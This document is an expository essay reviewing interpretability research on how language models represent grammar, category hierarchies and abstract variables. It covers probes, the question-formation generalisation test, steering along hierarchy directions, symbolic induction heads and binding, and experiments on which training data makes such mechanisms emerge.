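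For stability, it matters more whether models with clearer trees also have better grammar. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) studied 32 open-weight models and found that a model's probing results did not predict its scores on tests of particular grammatical constructions. A high probe score is therefore a poor reason to expect reliable grammar. The probes may miss the structure that the models use, or the models may share enough structure that other differences decide the scores.

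Interventions give better evidence that grammatical structure affects the output. In the fragment "While the chef cooked the fish", the fish may be what the chef cooked or the subject of a new clause, as in "While the chef cooked, the fish burned". *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) tested models on ambiguities like this, and they typically favoured the first reading. The researchers turned on internal features that detect subjects, turned off those that detect objects, and changed those that mark the end of a clause. This reversed the models' preference, whereas removing the same number of random features had no effect.

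A word's position in the sentence might still explain some successful edits, since subjects usually come early in English. McCoy and colleagues tested this by editing internal representations in two tasks: turning active sentences into passive ones and changing the tense of verbs. Edits that followed sentence structure were highly accurate, while edits that followed only word order mostly failed. This is evidence that structure influences what these networks write, but not that it helps them handle unfamiliar sentences.

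### The question-formation test

Another experiment measures generalisation directly by training a network on sentences that fit two rules, then testing it on sentences where the rules disagree. To turn a statement into a question, English speakers move an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. One rule is to move the first auxiliary in the sentence. The other is to move the auxiliary that belongs to the main verb, which requires some grasp of the sentence's structure.

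| Statement | Linear rule | Tree rule |
|---|---|---|
| My walrus does move. | Does my walrus move? | Does my walrus move? |
| My walrus does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? |
| My walrus who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? |

All the training questions are made from statements like the first two. Statements like the third appear in training only in a copying task, so the network has been trained on that sentence type but not on turning it into a question. On the test, a network that follows the linear rule should score 0%, and one that follows the tree rule should score 100%.

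Early results favoured the linear rule. In 2020, McCoy, Frank and Linzen found that recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, did not learn the tree rule from such data, and later work found the same for transformers. In 2023, Murty and colleagues trained transformers for much longer and found that they began to follow the tree rule on new sentences well after reaching perfect accuracy on the training data. The researchers called this structural grokking, after "grokking", a term for generalisation that appears long after a network has fitted its training data.

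Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* that these studies also differed in their training objective. In the earlier studies, the network received the statement as input and learned only to produce the question. Murty and colleagues used language modelling, where the network learns to predict every token of both sentences. For "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" and its question, the network learns from all 21 tokens (including punctuation and a task marker) instead of only the ten in the question.

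Ahuja and colleagues therefore compared five objectives on five tasks: question formation in English and German, changing active sentences to passive, changing past tense to present, and simple verb agreement. Each training set except the one for verb agreement had 100,000 examples, half of which were copying examples. The transformers were small (18 million parameters for English question formation) and went through the data 24 times. The researchers ran each experiment with five random seeds, which set a network's starting values.

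Nearly all the networks scored close to 100% on new sentences of the familiar kinds. Only those trained on language modelling also scored high on the new constructions in all five tasks. They averaged 76% on English question formation, but networks trained on the same data from different random seeds varied widely, with some reaching 100% and others falling well short.

The objective that came closest to full language modelling also predicts token by token, but learns only from the question. With 12 layers it averaged 60% in English, and three of its five training runs were perfect. It could match full language modelling in German question formation and the passive task. Learning to predict the statement too may therefore help, but may not always be necessary. A recurrent network also learned the tree rule in question formation when Ahuja and colleagues trained it as a language model, so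 the effect isn't limited to transformers.

### Two rules in one network

Ahuja and colleagues found that a network keeps the linear rule when it switches to following the tree rule. They switched off selected attention heads in a trained network, leaving its weights unchanged, to search for smaller networks inside it that followed each rule.

After 15,000 training steps, one network scored 30% on the new questions. With one selection of heads it scored 100%, and with another it scored 0% while still handling familiar questions perfectly. The search for the successful heads used the right answers to 100 examples of the new construction. But the same search found no such heads in networks with random weights, so the search alone did not create the rule.

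The heads for the linear rule became detectable after about 6,000 steps, and those for the tree rule after about 9,000. At that point the whole network still scored only 5% on new questions, even though it contained everything it needed to follow the tree rule. Later its behaviour moved towards the tree rule, but the heads for the linear rule remained detectable. This is a strong counterexample to the idea that a good internal structure is enough for good behaviour.

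The effect was much clearer when the researchers removed the ambiguity by adding 10,000 examples that fitted only the tree rule. The networks then generalised perfectly within a few thousand steps, and a search over 128 settings found no subnetwork for the linear rule. But competing subnetworks may not be the whole explanation, because networks with one attention head per layer averaged about 70% on the test even though the search found no subnetwork for either rule in them.

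### Verb classes before individual verbs

These networks learned from artificial sentences, where the right classes and rules are known in advance. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) studied how word classes emerge as GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, learns from ordinary web text. They tracked 450 versions saved over 400,000 training steps.

Verbs such as "give" and "sell" are often followed by "to the" and a recipient, whereas "go" and "walk" are followed by "to the" and a place. A model might learn "give" and "sell" separately and only later treat them alike, or it might first learn a rough difference between the two groups and fill in the details later. To find out which happens, Jian and Manning averaged the model's next-token probabilities after each verb and its preposition, then calculated how much these averages differed between verbs.

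For verbs of giving and verbs of motion, the difference between the classes appeared 50 training steps before differences within either class. For another pair of classes, verbs like "meet" and verbs like "spray", both kinds of difference appeared at the same time. Verbs within a class went on diverging until the end of training. The evidence therefore supports the claim that classes emerge no later than individual verbs more firmly than the claim that they emerge first. A simple learner that counted which words occur near each verb separated individual verbs before classes, so the language model's order doesn't just follow from the word counts.

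Jian and Manning's measurements of the model's predictions show that it treated verbs as members of a class early on, but they don't locate a representation of that class inside the model.

### Concept categories as directions

Hierarchies of categories can also have a geometric form. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) studied the matrix that turns a model's final vector into a score for each token. They applied a suitable linear transformation, represented each category as a vector, and predicted that the step from a category's vector to a subcategory's vector would be perpendicular to the category's vector.

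In two dimensions, let "animal" be (3, 0), "mammal" (3, 2) and "bird" (3, −2). The step from "animal" to "mammal" is (0, 2), and its dot product with the "animal" vector is 3 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0, so the two are perpendicular. Moving from "bird" to "mammal" changes only the second coordinate, so the model can change which kind of animal it is representing without making it any less of an animal. Park and colleagues tested this with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words into categories, and found the predicted pattern in Gemma and Llama 3 models. Such a test needs careful controls because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular anyway.

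Park's method applies only to the output matrix and to concepts that fit in one token, which excludes names such as "Babe Ruth". *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) examines the intermediate layers of Llama and Qwen3 models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. It covers locations, research topics, people, organisations and organisms.

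Take the phrase "Osaka is part of". Sakata and colleagues approximate the model's computation by a linear map from an earlier vector for the child, "Osaka", to a later vector for the parent, "Japan":

$$R_r(s) = W_r s + b_r$$

Here $r$ stands for one step of the hierarchy, such as city to country, and each step in each domain has its own map. Applying the map in reverse to the vectors for "Japan" gives a direction $v$ that stands for "part of Japan". To classify a new place, the researchers compute the product of its vector with the direction for every possible parent and choose the parent with the largest product. For locations, they learned the maps from Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on Asia and Africa.

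They also used the directions for steering. To move Paris from France to Germany, they subtracted "part of France" from the vector at "Paris" and added "part of Germany". They did this at every layer, in proportion to the length of the vector there. The edit counted as successful if "Germany" became more probable than "France". For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| Domain | Correct parent identified | Successful steering |
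|---|---|---|
| Locations | 68% | 67% |
| Research topics | 52% | 35% |
| People | 89% | 65% |
| Organisations | 93% | 57% |
| Organisms | 72% | 57% |

A standard linear classifier identified the correct parent less often in every domain, even though its training data included some of the test examples. The edits moved Hank Aaron from the category of baseball players to that of soccer players, but failed to move LeBron James from basketball players to tennis players.

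The results at different levels were sometimes inconsistent. The method placed Leping, a Chinese city, in India, but correctly placed it in Eastern Asia one level up. It correctly classed dolphins as cetaceans (the group that includes whales), but then classed them as fish. The researchers had kept only relations that the models answered correctly in a multiple-choice test, so these errors probably reflect the limits of the linear maps more than gaps in the models' knowledge. Still, reading the right parent at each of several levels achieves less than finding a single consistent tree.

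The maps worked best with about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose vectors have roughly 3,000 to 5,000. These dimensions were largely specific to a domain. A map learned from locations could often still identify parents in another domain, but steering with it was much less successful and almost never worked for some pairs of domains. Domains therefore share more of the information that a probe can read than of the information that changes the prediction.

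Sakata and colleagues also compared the overall shapes of the sets of vectors. The average distance between two hierarchical domains was 1.88 on their measure, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text. They conclude that models organise hierarchies in a similar way across domains. However, the gap between the two distances may be partly due to the learned maps, which were applied to the vectors for the hierarchical domains but not to those for the ordinary nouns.

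A larger model did not have a clearer linear hierarchy. Among the organism examples that all four models answered correctly, steering succeeded in 65% of cases for Llama 3.2 3B but only 12% for Qwen3 14B. Qwen3 14B may encode the categories in a way that these linear edits miss. None of these results shows that models with clearer categories contradict themselves less often, for instance by calling a dolphin both a mammal and a fish.

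### Why training on tokens produces levels

Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a Theory of How the Structure of Language Is Acquired by Deep Neural Networks*, offer one explanation based on how the data is produced. They generated artificial text from a tree of hidden symbols and calculated how strongly tokens at different distances are correlated. In English, for example, the hidden symbol "plural subject" could appear as "the cats" or "the keys on the table", and both make "are" more likely than "is" later on. A learner that groups phrases by what tends to follow them will put these two together, and so recover the hidden symbol.

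The learner can then repeat the process with the groups. Higher levels of the tree connect tokens that are further apart. Correlations between these tokens are weaker, so it takes more text to distinguish them from chance. In Cagnetta and Wyart's artificial languages, models with more training data could therefore recover higher levels. On this account, a hierarchy forms inside the model because the process that generates the text has one, and finding it improves next-token prediction.

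This still leaves the question of why a network would learn the tree rule when a linear rule fits the same data and seems simpler. Ahuja and colleagues argue that the comparison should be between whole grammars, because a language model has to predict every word. They scored each candidate grammar $G$ on the training data $D$ using Bayes' rule:

$$p(G \mid D) \propto p(D \mid G)\, p(G)$$

The first factor on the right is higher when the grammar fits the data closely, and the second is higher when the grammar has fewer categories and rules. The table gives the logarithm of the combined score for two sets of verb-agreement sentences, so the number closest to zero is best.

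| Grammar | 12 sentence types | 120 sentence types |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-based | −203 | −1,006 |
| Linear, with the verb matching the latest noun | −220 | −1,235 |
| List of memorised sentence types | −311 | −5,141 |
| Any kind of word can follow any other | −172 | −2,355 |

With 120 sentence types, the tree-based grammar scores best. It needs 38 rules, while the linear one needs 63 because it has to repeat many of them for each combination of phrases. With only 12 types, the crude grammar in the last row scores best. Consistent with these scores, transformers trained on the varied data nearly always chose the verb that agreed with the true subject, while those trained on the narrow data favoured neither rule.

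The ranking stayed the same across many strengths of the complexity penalty. However, the evidence comes from only two datasets, and the researchers wrote the main grammars by hand. If the pattern holds more widely, generalisation would depend on the variety of sentence structures in the training data as well as the amount of data.

### Categories that appear and fade

Shared continuations explain how a model might group short phrases, but they become rare as the context gets longer. A passage of a thousand words will almost never occur twice with different next words. If each context has only one recorded continuation, a theory called neural collapse predicts that training will eventually push the vectors for contexts with different continuations equally far apart. Contexts followed by "cup" would then be as far from those followed by "plate" as from those followed by "sadness".

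In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on three artificial languages to see how categories could form under these conditions. In the simplest language, the only correct answer to an input such as "768, dark red, small circle" was "red circle". Each of the 800 inputs had its own identification number, and the eight answers combined two colours with four shapes. Under the training objective, "red circle" was no more similar to "red square" than to "blue star".

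Early in training, the networks nevertheless arranged their inputs by colour and shape. Zhao and colleagues applied representational similarity analysis to the final layer, and in some networks the correlation with the pattern expected from shared attributes came close to 1. Later in training, this correlation fell and the vectors moved towards the equal spacing that the theory predicts. The largest networks showed both stages most clearly, so a lack of room to store the answers separately does not fully explain the early categories.

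A simplified model, which sums the vectors of the input words and scales the result to a fixed length, went through the same stages. Its first updates suggest how the categories arise. "Dark red" and "light red" never occur in the same input, but both occur with the answers "red circle", "red square", "red triangle" and "red star", so training starts by moving their vectors towards roughly the same mixture of answers. This can happen even when every whole context is unique, because individual words recur across contexts. Zhao and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the first step of training favours the attribute-based arrangement, while the optimal solution is the evenly spaced one.

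Their third language had a grammar tree. Brackets marked each word's position in the tree, and that position determined which earlier word set the category of the answer, so the networks could not just use a fixed place in the sequence. The categories took longer to appear and remained faintly visible after 10,000 passes through the data, especially in networks with only 8 or 16 dimensions.

Developers usually train language models on mostly fresh text rather than repeating a small dataset thousands of times. Categories in a large model may therefore never reach the stage where they fade, though Zhao and colleagues leave this open. It is also unclear whether fading would do harm. In image classification, researchers have linked the evenly spaced arrangement to good generalisation, so a model could lose visible category structure and still behave well on new inputs.

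Categories came early in Zhao's networks, which needed them to predict their training answers. The tree rule for questions came late in Murty's networks, where the linear rule was already good enough for the training questions. The order in which structures appear probably depends on how much each helps with the training data at that point.

### From early layers to late ones

Zhao and colleagues took their main measurements from the last layer. Across layers, the arrangement by answer was generally strongest near the output, while categories could be visible in earlier layers. This makes sense because the model uses the last layer's vector to predict the next token. After "The cats near the dog", that vector has to give "sleep" a high score, and any information about cats that doesn't help predict the next token is of no further use at that position.

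In an older view, abstraction rises steadily with depth. In 2019, Tenney and colleagues described BERT as a kind of pipeline that handled parts of speech in lower layers and more complex relations in higher ones. The structural probe's results fit this view only in part. The probe recovered trees best from layers 15 and 16 of BERT-large's 24 layers and from layer 7 of BERT-base's 12, so tree information was easiest to recover somewhere past the middle and harder towards the end.

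Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found a related pattern without probing for a particular kind of grammar. They measured intrinsic dimension, the fewest coordinates needed to describe how a set of vectors varies. Points along a curved wire, for example, have an intrinsic dimension of one, even though the wire bends through three-dimensional space. Across five language models and three sets of text, intrinsic dimension peaked in the middle layers.

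The vectors in this phase were the first that worked well for other language tasks, and vectors from one model could be used to predict those from another. Cheng and colleagues interpret the phase as the point where a model first builds a full abstract description of its input. Models in which the phase began earlier were also better at next-token prediction, but that is not one of the four measures of stability, and a better model might have an earlier phase for other reasons.

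Looking only at the best layer for reading a structure can also mislead us about how many layers contain it. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) therefore reports the share of layers in which each grammatical effect appears. When the researchers patched activations, the model's internal grammatical distances changed mostly near the layer where the original effect was strongest. A structure may be readable from many layers even if patching can manipulate it in only a few.

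Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found little sign that Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 models use extra layers to carry out longer chains of reasoning in a single pass, as would be expected if each layer built on the abstractions of the one before. Layers in the second half of a model changed the residual stream much less than those in the first half, and skipping a layer in the second half had less effect on later computation. They also found no evidence that models used more of their depth when a question required more steps.

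They also learned linear maps between a shallow model and a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of one model corresponded to the middle of the other. The deeper model seems to spread similar computations over more layers, making finer adjustments to the vector instead of adding new levels of abstraction.

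## Variables that stand for roles rather than words

Categories such as "plural noun" and "mammal" depend on the word itself, but a word's place in a pattern does not. Any other word could replace "dog" as the first item in a pattern, so to continue the pattern with new words, a model needs something like a variable for that place.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for such variables with two simple rules. In an ABA sequence the third item repeats the first, and in an ABB sequence it repeats the second. Each problem gave the model two complete examples and an unfinished one, all made of random tokens:

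| Rule | First example | Second example | Unfinished example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |

Knowing which tokens usually occur together doesn't help here. In a 1999 study of seven-month-old infants, Marcus and colleagues used rules of this kind as evidence that human thought involves symbols. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B solved 95% of the problems.

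### Three kinds of attention head

An attention head sets its weights by comparing a vector from the current position, called the query, with a vector from each earlier position, called a key. It then uses those weights to add up other vectors, called values. Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of heads solve these problems in sequence.

In the ABA problem, symbol abstraction heads in the early layers act at the third token of each complete example. At the second "iac", they give most weight to the first "iac", because the two tokens match. The value they copy from there mainly encodes the earlier token's position in the example. The result, the variable A, therefore amounts to "same as the first item" and would be much the same if the repeated token were "ptest". In the ABB problem, the third token matches the second, and the result is the variable B.

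At the end of the prompt, symbolic induction heads in the intermediate layers give most weight to the third item of each complete example and collect the variable stored there, in effect predicting that A comes next. Retrieval heads in later layers then give most weight to the token that fills role A in the unfinished example, "ks", and copy it. The variable works like a pointer in a computer program, which holds the location of some data instead of the data itself.

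Ordinary induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022, work directly on tokens. When "iac" appears a second time, the head finds the first "iac" and raises the probability of whatever followed it. This doesn't help with "ks ixe", since neither token appeared earlier in the prompt. Yang and colleagues scored every head in Llama on both kinds of induction and found almost no correlation between the scores (0.11).

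### Changing the variable without changing the words

The two problems in the table have the same answer, which makes them useful for activation patching. Suppose a researcher runs the ABB problem, saves a head's output at the third token of each complete example, and copies it into the ABA run. The third tokens are "iac" and "ptest" in both runs, so if the head encodes only tokens, the answer should stay "ks". If it encodes the variable, the patch should turn the ABA problem into an ABB problem, and the answer should become "ixe". Neither run would produce "ixe" without the patch, so that result couldn't come from copying the ABB run's answer.

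To find symbolic induction heads, Yang and colleagues made the same patch at the end of the prompt. For retrieval heads they used two ABA problems that differed only in the order of the last two tokens, so that the variable stayed the same and the answer changed. They measured the effect of each patch as

$$s = (z'_{\text{ixe}} - z'_{\text{ks}}) - (z_{\text{ixe}} - z_{\text{ks}})$$

where $z$ is the model's score for a token before the patch and $z'$ is its score afterwards. If the scores for "ixe" and "ks" start at 9 and 12 and the patch changes them to 11 and 10, then $s = 1 - (-3) = 4$.

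The effects appeared at the predicted positions and in the predicted order of layers, and a fairly small share of the model's 5,120 heads produced them. Removing the highest-scoring heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the right answer towards zero. When the researchers instead removed low-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost every head in the model to have the same effect.

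In a similarity analysis, the outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads varied mainly with the variable but also somewhat with the token, so the variables were not perfectly abstract. However, a classifier trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was over 98% accurate on a completely different set, which shows that part of each output represented the rule independently of the tokens.

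### Other models, other tasks

Yang and colleagues ran the patching tests on 12 more models, from the GPT-2, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Given ten complete examples, every model outside the GPT-2 family was nearly perfect, and each of these models had all three kinds of head. The GPT-2 models did badly and had no clear symbol abstraction heads. This fits the proposed explanation, but the GPT-2 models are older and also differ from the others in size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the heads.

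The same three stages appeared in problems about alphabetical order and in verbal analogies based on synonyms or antonyms. Many of the heads that mattered for ABA and ABB also mattered for the letter problems. The correlations were lower for verbal analogies, and some were negative. The model seems to repeat a strategy with partly different heads rather than use one general mechanism for any relation.

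A model can also have the heads and still give wrong answers. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, followed the three stages in three model families as the number of examples in the prompt grew. The stages were detectable and functioning long before the models became accurate, and the causal contribution of single heads grew up to eightfold between one example and ten. Patching activations between prompts with different numbers of examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56% with no complete example and from 17% to 88% with one. The second increase is more informative because one example is enough to determine the rule, yet the unpatched models usually failed to apply it. With no complete example, the patch has to supply the rule because nothing in the prompt determines it.

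### Binding

Retrieval heads can find the right token only if the model has linked "ks" to the variable A. Yang and colleagues assume this link without testing it, relying on Feng and Steinhardt's work on how language models track which attribute belongs to which entity.

Take the text "Alice friendly Bob tall", followed by the question "Bob". On Feng and Steinhardt's account, the model adds one identifier vector to both "Alice" and "friendly" and another to both "Bob" and "tall". These are binding IDs. In a toy version, let the first two numbers of each vector describe the word and the last two hold the identifier:

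| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| Alice | (5, 2, 1, 0) |
| friendly | (3, 7, 1, 0) |
| Bob | (4, 1, 0, 1) |
| tall | (6, 2, 0, 1) |

To answer the question, the model finds the earlier "Bob", reads its identifier (0, 1), and retrieves the attribute with the same identifier, "tall". Swapping the identifiers of "friendly" and "tall" should change the answer to "friendly".

Binding IDs can rely on addition instead of Smolensky's multiplication of fillers by roles because a transformer keeps a separate vector for every token, so "Alice" and "Bob" never go into the same sum.

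### What makes the mechanism form

The training data of large models such as Llama is already fixed, so studying them cannot show why these heads developed. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch and varied the training data. Most of the networks were transformers with the same design as GPT-2 small. Each prompt contained a complete three-token example and the first two tokens of a second example, and the network had to predict the last token.

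Three heads in an early layer behaved like the symbol abstraction heads in Llama. They gave most weight to the matching token, their outputs were similar for any two examples of the same rule, and patching them changed the answer. But the small networks had no symbolic induction or retrieval heads, and they seem to have applied the rule by a rotation instead.

In a toy version, the vector at the last position is (5, 7), where 5 stands for "ks" in the A place of the unfinished example and 7 stands for "ixe" in the B place. The second number always determines the output. Under ABB the vector stays the same, so the output is 7, or "ixe". Under ABA the network rotates the vector by 90 degrees to (−7, 5), so the output is 5, or "ks".

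Li and Webb tested this account with probes. The unfinished example always used the same two tokens, in either order, and they trained each probe on one rule to predict whether a particular one of the tokens was the right answer. Under that rule, the token's role determines whether it is right, so a probe could learn to detect either the role or the answer. The same role gives the opposite answer under the other rule, so testing the probes there distinguished the two. The predictions of probes from layers 0 to 4 matched the token's role every time, and those from layer 7 onwards matched the right answer every time. The network therefore changes from representing roles to representing the answer between layers 4 and 7. A rotation would explain this change, but other operations could too.

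Li and Webb compared how far networks rely on an abstract role by measuring a flip rate. For each layer, they averaged the vectors at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts. They then used the difference between the two averages to edit the vector at that position in new prompts, from ABA towards ABB or the reverse. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the edited network gives exactly the answer the other rule requires. For "iac ilege iac ks ixe", the answer has to change from "ks" to "ixe".

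One weakness is that the edit applies to all layers at once. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so the total change can be larger than any difference between two ordinary prompts and may put the network in an unnatural state.

More varied data gave higher flip rates on each of the four measures of variety:

| What varied | Low variety | High variety |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct training prompts | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
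| Vocabulary size | 50: 0%; 100: 5% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Share of tokens restricted to one role | 100%: near 0% | 0%: 98% |

Two of the comparisons are harder to interpret than they seem. Networks with too few training prompts never learned to solve new problems, so their low flip rates are expected. The comparison between two rules and ten also changed the pattern length, because the two rules were the usual three-token patterns and the ten were five-token patterns such as ABCBA.

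Vocabulary size may matter because a small vocabulary allows few enough examples for a network to memorise. With 50 tokens there are 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs and two rules, which makes 4,900 possible examples. Each would appear about 400 times in two million training prompts, so a network could memorise which rule "iac ilege iac" belongs to. With 10,000 tokens there are about 200 million possible examples, and about 99% of them would never occur in training. Comparing the tokens works for every example, including those. Li and Webb describe the alternative solution only as one based on statistics of individual tokens, so memorising whole examples is a guess at what the small-vocabulary networks do.

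These flip rates were measured when each network first reached 95% accuracy. With vocabularies of 50 or 100, the flip rate rose sharply long after the network had started to answer new prompts correctly. This resembles the late change to the tree rule in question formation, except that here accuracy was already high. The flip rate also depended on network size. With 50 tokens, it was 0% for the standard 12-layer network and 96% for a tiny two-layer network when each reached 95% accuracy. The tiny network took longer to learn the task, and Li and Webb think it lacked the capacity for the statistical solution. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) likewise reports that a two-layer model can learn an abstract template and use it to generate correct output.

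### Reversing the roles

The most direct evidence about stability comes from the networks trained with some tokens in only one role. For example, "iac" and "ks" might fill only role A in training, while "ilege" and "ixe" fill only role B. The rule is then ABA if the third token of a complete example is an A token and ABB if it is a B token, so the network can identify the rule without comparing two tokens.

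Li and Webb then swapped the two groups. In "ilege iac ilege ixe ks", the rule is still ABA, so the answer is "ixe". But "ilege" was a B token in training. A network that relies on the shortcut will treat the prompt as ABB and answer "ks".

On prompts like those in training, every network was close to perfect, even when all tokens had fixed roles. On reversed prompts, networks with a vocabulary of 100 got worse as the share of restricted tokens rose, and they failed when all tokens were restricted. Networks with a larger vocabulary did well whatever the share. All these networks would have looked about equally good on an ordinary test, although some depended on a regularity that could disappear.

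This result concerns generalisation to unfamiliar inputs, and it comes closer than most to comparing otherwise similar networks. But Li and Webb changed the data, and more varied data could improve behaviour through something other than the mechanism that the flip rate measures. If the mechanism is responsible, flip rate and accuracy on reversed prompts should rise and fall together.

They do so only in part. With 100 tokens, both fell as more tokens had fixed roles. But with the same vocabulary and no restricted tokens, networks solved new problems when their flip rate was still about 5%, so a high flip rate isn't necessary for correct answers. The fall from 98% to near 0% in the last row of the table is harder to interpret, because Li and Webb don't state the vocabulary size. If it was 100, the result would be hard to reconcile with the 5% flip rate they report elsewhere for unrestricted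 tokens. If it was larger, networks that passed the reversed test had almost no flips, so the flip rate doesn't explain why they passed.

This could happen if a network learned to answer with whichever token of the unfinished example belongs to the same group as the third token. This always works in training, and still works after the reversal. In "ilege iac ilege ixe ks", both "ilege" and "ixe" come from the old B group, so the network correctly answers "ixe" without checking whether any two tokens are identical.

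Such a network could also have a flip rate near zero. Li and Webb measured flips by editing reversed prompts with average vectors from unreversed ones. In this network, the edit that should turn ABA into ABB would make "ilege", already a B token, look even more like one. Prompts that draw the tokens for both roles from the same group would distinguish this strategy from a real comparison of tokens. Passing the reversed test rules out the simplest shortcut, but a network can pass it without an abstract variable.

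### Networks without attention

Transformers seem well suited to this kind of computation because attention compares tokens directly and keeps the vectors it compares separate from the vectors it copies. Li and Webb removed these advantages one at a time, using a vocabulary of 10,000. The flip rate was 100% both when they gave the feed-forward network separate weights at each position and when they made queries, keys and values identical. It averaged about 90% when they replaced the usual comparison of queries and keys with a small learned network.

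They also trained a multilayer perceptron, which has no attention and receives all the tokens at once as one long vector. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs. Like the transformers, it failed on reversed prompts when the vocabulary was small and many tokens were restricted. It took about 40,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

Li and Webb conclude that varied data, rather than architecture, is the main cause. That seems right for prompts of five tokens. But their perceptron has only 16 input slots, each fixed to one position, so it is weak evidence about ordinary text, where a role can appear anywhere. They also don't establish how the perceptron implements the mechanism.

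Binding followed a similar pattern. In prompts of the form "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", with arbitrary tokens in place of the words, Li and Webb swapped the average vector for questions about the first pair with the average vector for questions about the second. After the swap, 23% of answers switched to the other attribute with a vocabulary of five, and close to 100% did with larger vocabularies. The share fell from 100% to 44% as tokens became restricted to serving only as entities or only as attributes, and it was 100% in both a transformer and a perceptron. The first pair always occupied the same two positions in these prompts, so the binding ID may simply be a position, whereas a long text would require a more flexible one.

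### Inferring a hidden context

Varied data may help in more than one way. Changing the structure inside a network directly and then testing its behaviour avoids this problem. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, tried this in a task where the rule changes without warning. The model is given a nonsense word, such as "baf" or "teq", and has to choose left or right. Correct answers earn $25 or $5, and wrong ones earn nothing. After 15 to 32 trials, the correct response to every word reverses.

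Suppose "baf" has meant left and "teq" has meant right, and then the meanings switch. The model has no evidence of the switch when "baf" next comes up, so it answers "left" and is wrong. If "teq" comes next, a model that learns each word separately will still answer "right", but a model that represents the hidden context can infer that all the meanings have reversed and answer "left". Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if the model beat chance on these first opportunities to infer a switch.

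Before any further training, the 11 open-weight Llama and Qwen models showed inference in only 16.2% of sessions, and the share was higher for larger models. Human participants showed inference more often, but the comparison is only approximate. Zeng and Wang excluded people who scored below 80% overall, and the models' prompts contained the correct response to each earlier trial, whereas people saw only the result of their own choice.

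An abstract representation of context should change in the same way for every word. Suppose the switch moves the vector for "baf" from (1, 0) to (1, 2) and the vector for "teq" from (4, 0) to (4, 2). Both move by (0, 2), so whatever the model does with that step for one word will also work for the other. The parallelism score measures how closely the directions of such steps match. It is 1 in this example, but would be 0 if "teq" moved by (2, 0) instead.

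| Measure | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
|---|---|---|
| Context read from words the classifier had not seen | 75.4% | 85.0% |
| Parallelism of context | 0.407 | 0.495 |
| Word identity read by a classifier | 99.2% | 99.4% |

Context transferred more easily between words in sessions with inference than in those without, especially in higher layers, while word identity was equally clear in both. But more of the sessions with inference came from larger models, where context also tended to be clearer, so model size may explain part of the difference.

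Zeng and Wang therefore trained one group of models to predict the responses and outcomes in sample sessions. They trained the other group only to make the steps for context, response and outcome parallel.

| Training | Sessions with inference | Accuracy on the first inference trial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 45% |
| Predicting the task | 76.1% | 77% |
| Parallel steps only | 43.2% | 63% |

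Predicting the task also made the representation of context more parallel, raising the score from 0.481 to 0.638. Training for parallel steps raised accuracy most, by 21 percentage points, when it acted on the higher layers. In the lower layers the gain was 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

This is the best evidence in these studies that abstract structure can improve behaviour, because the second kind of training never rewarded a correct answer. But it did use the correct answers, since the training loss sorted the model's vectors by the true context, response and outcome to decide which steps should be parallel. Part of the improvement could come from learning to separate the two contexts, whether or not the steps were parallel. Training a model to separate them without requiring parallel steps would help to settle this. The study is a preprint with blanks where some figure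 numbers should be, and it needs replication.

### How much the word "symbolic" claims

An obvious objection to all this work is that ABA and ABB are toy rules. A symbol abstraction head only has to indicate whether a token matched the first item or the second. Of the three things on Marcus's list, these experiments address operations over variables but don't test recursion, because A is always a single token.

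Yang and colleagues can reasonably reply that the random tokens rule out familiar word associations, that the representation of the variable largely survives a change of tokens, and that swapping this representation changes the answer as predicted. Fodor and Pylyshyn required the structure of a symbol system to cause its behaviour, and in these tasks it does. Yang and colleagues also say their results conflict with the description of language models as stochastic parrots. That is fair for the claim about surface statistics, but the results don't bear on Bender's separate claim about meaning.

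The term "variable" therefore seems justified, but "symbol system" does not yet. In an earlier version of their paper, Yang and colleagues wrote that the model more likely implements an approximate version of the three stages. In the later version, they leave the question open. Wessel's study also exists under the title *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, which does not include the word "symbolic".

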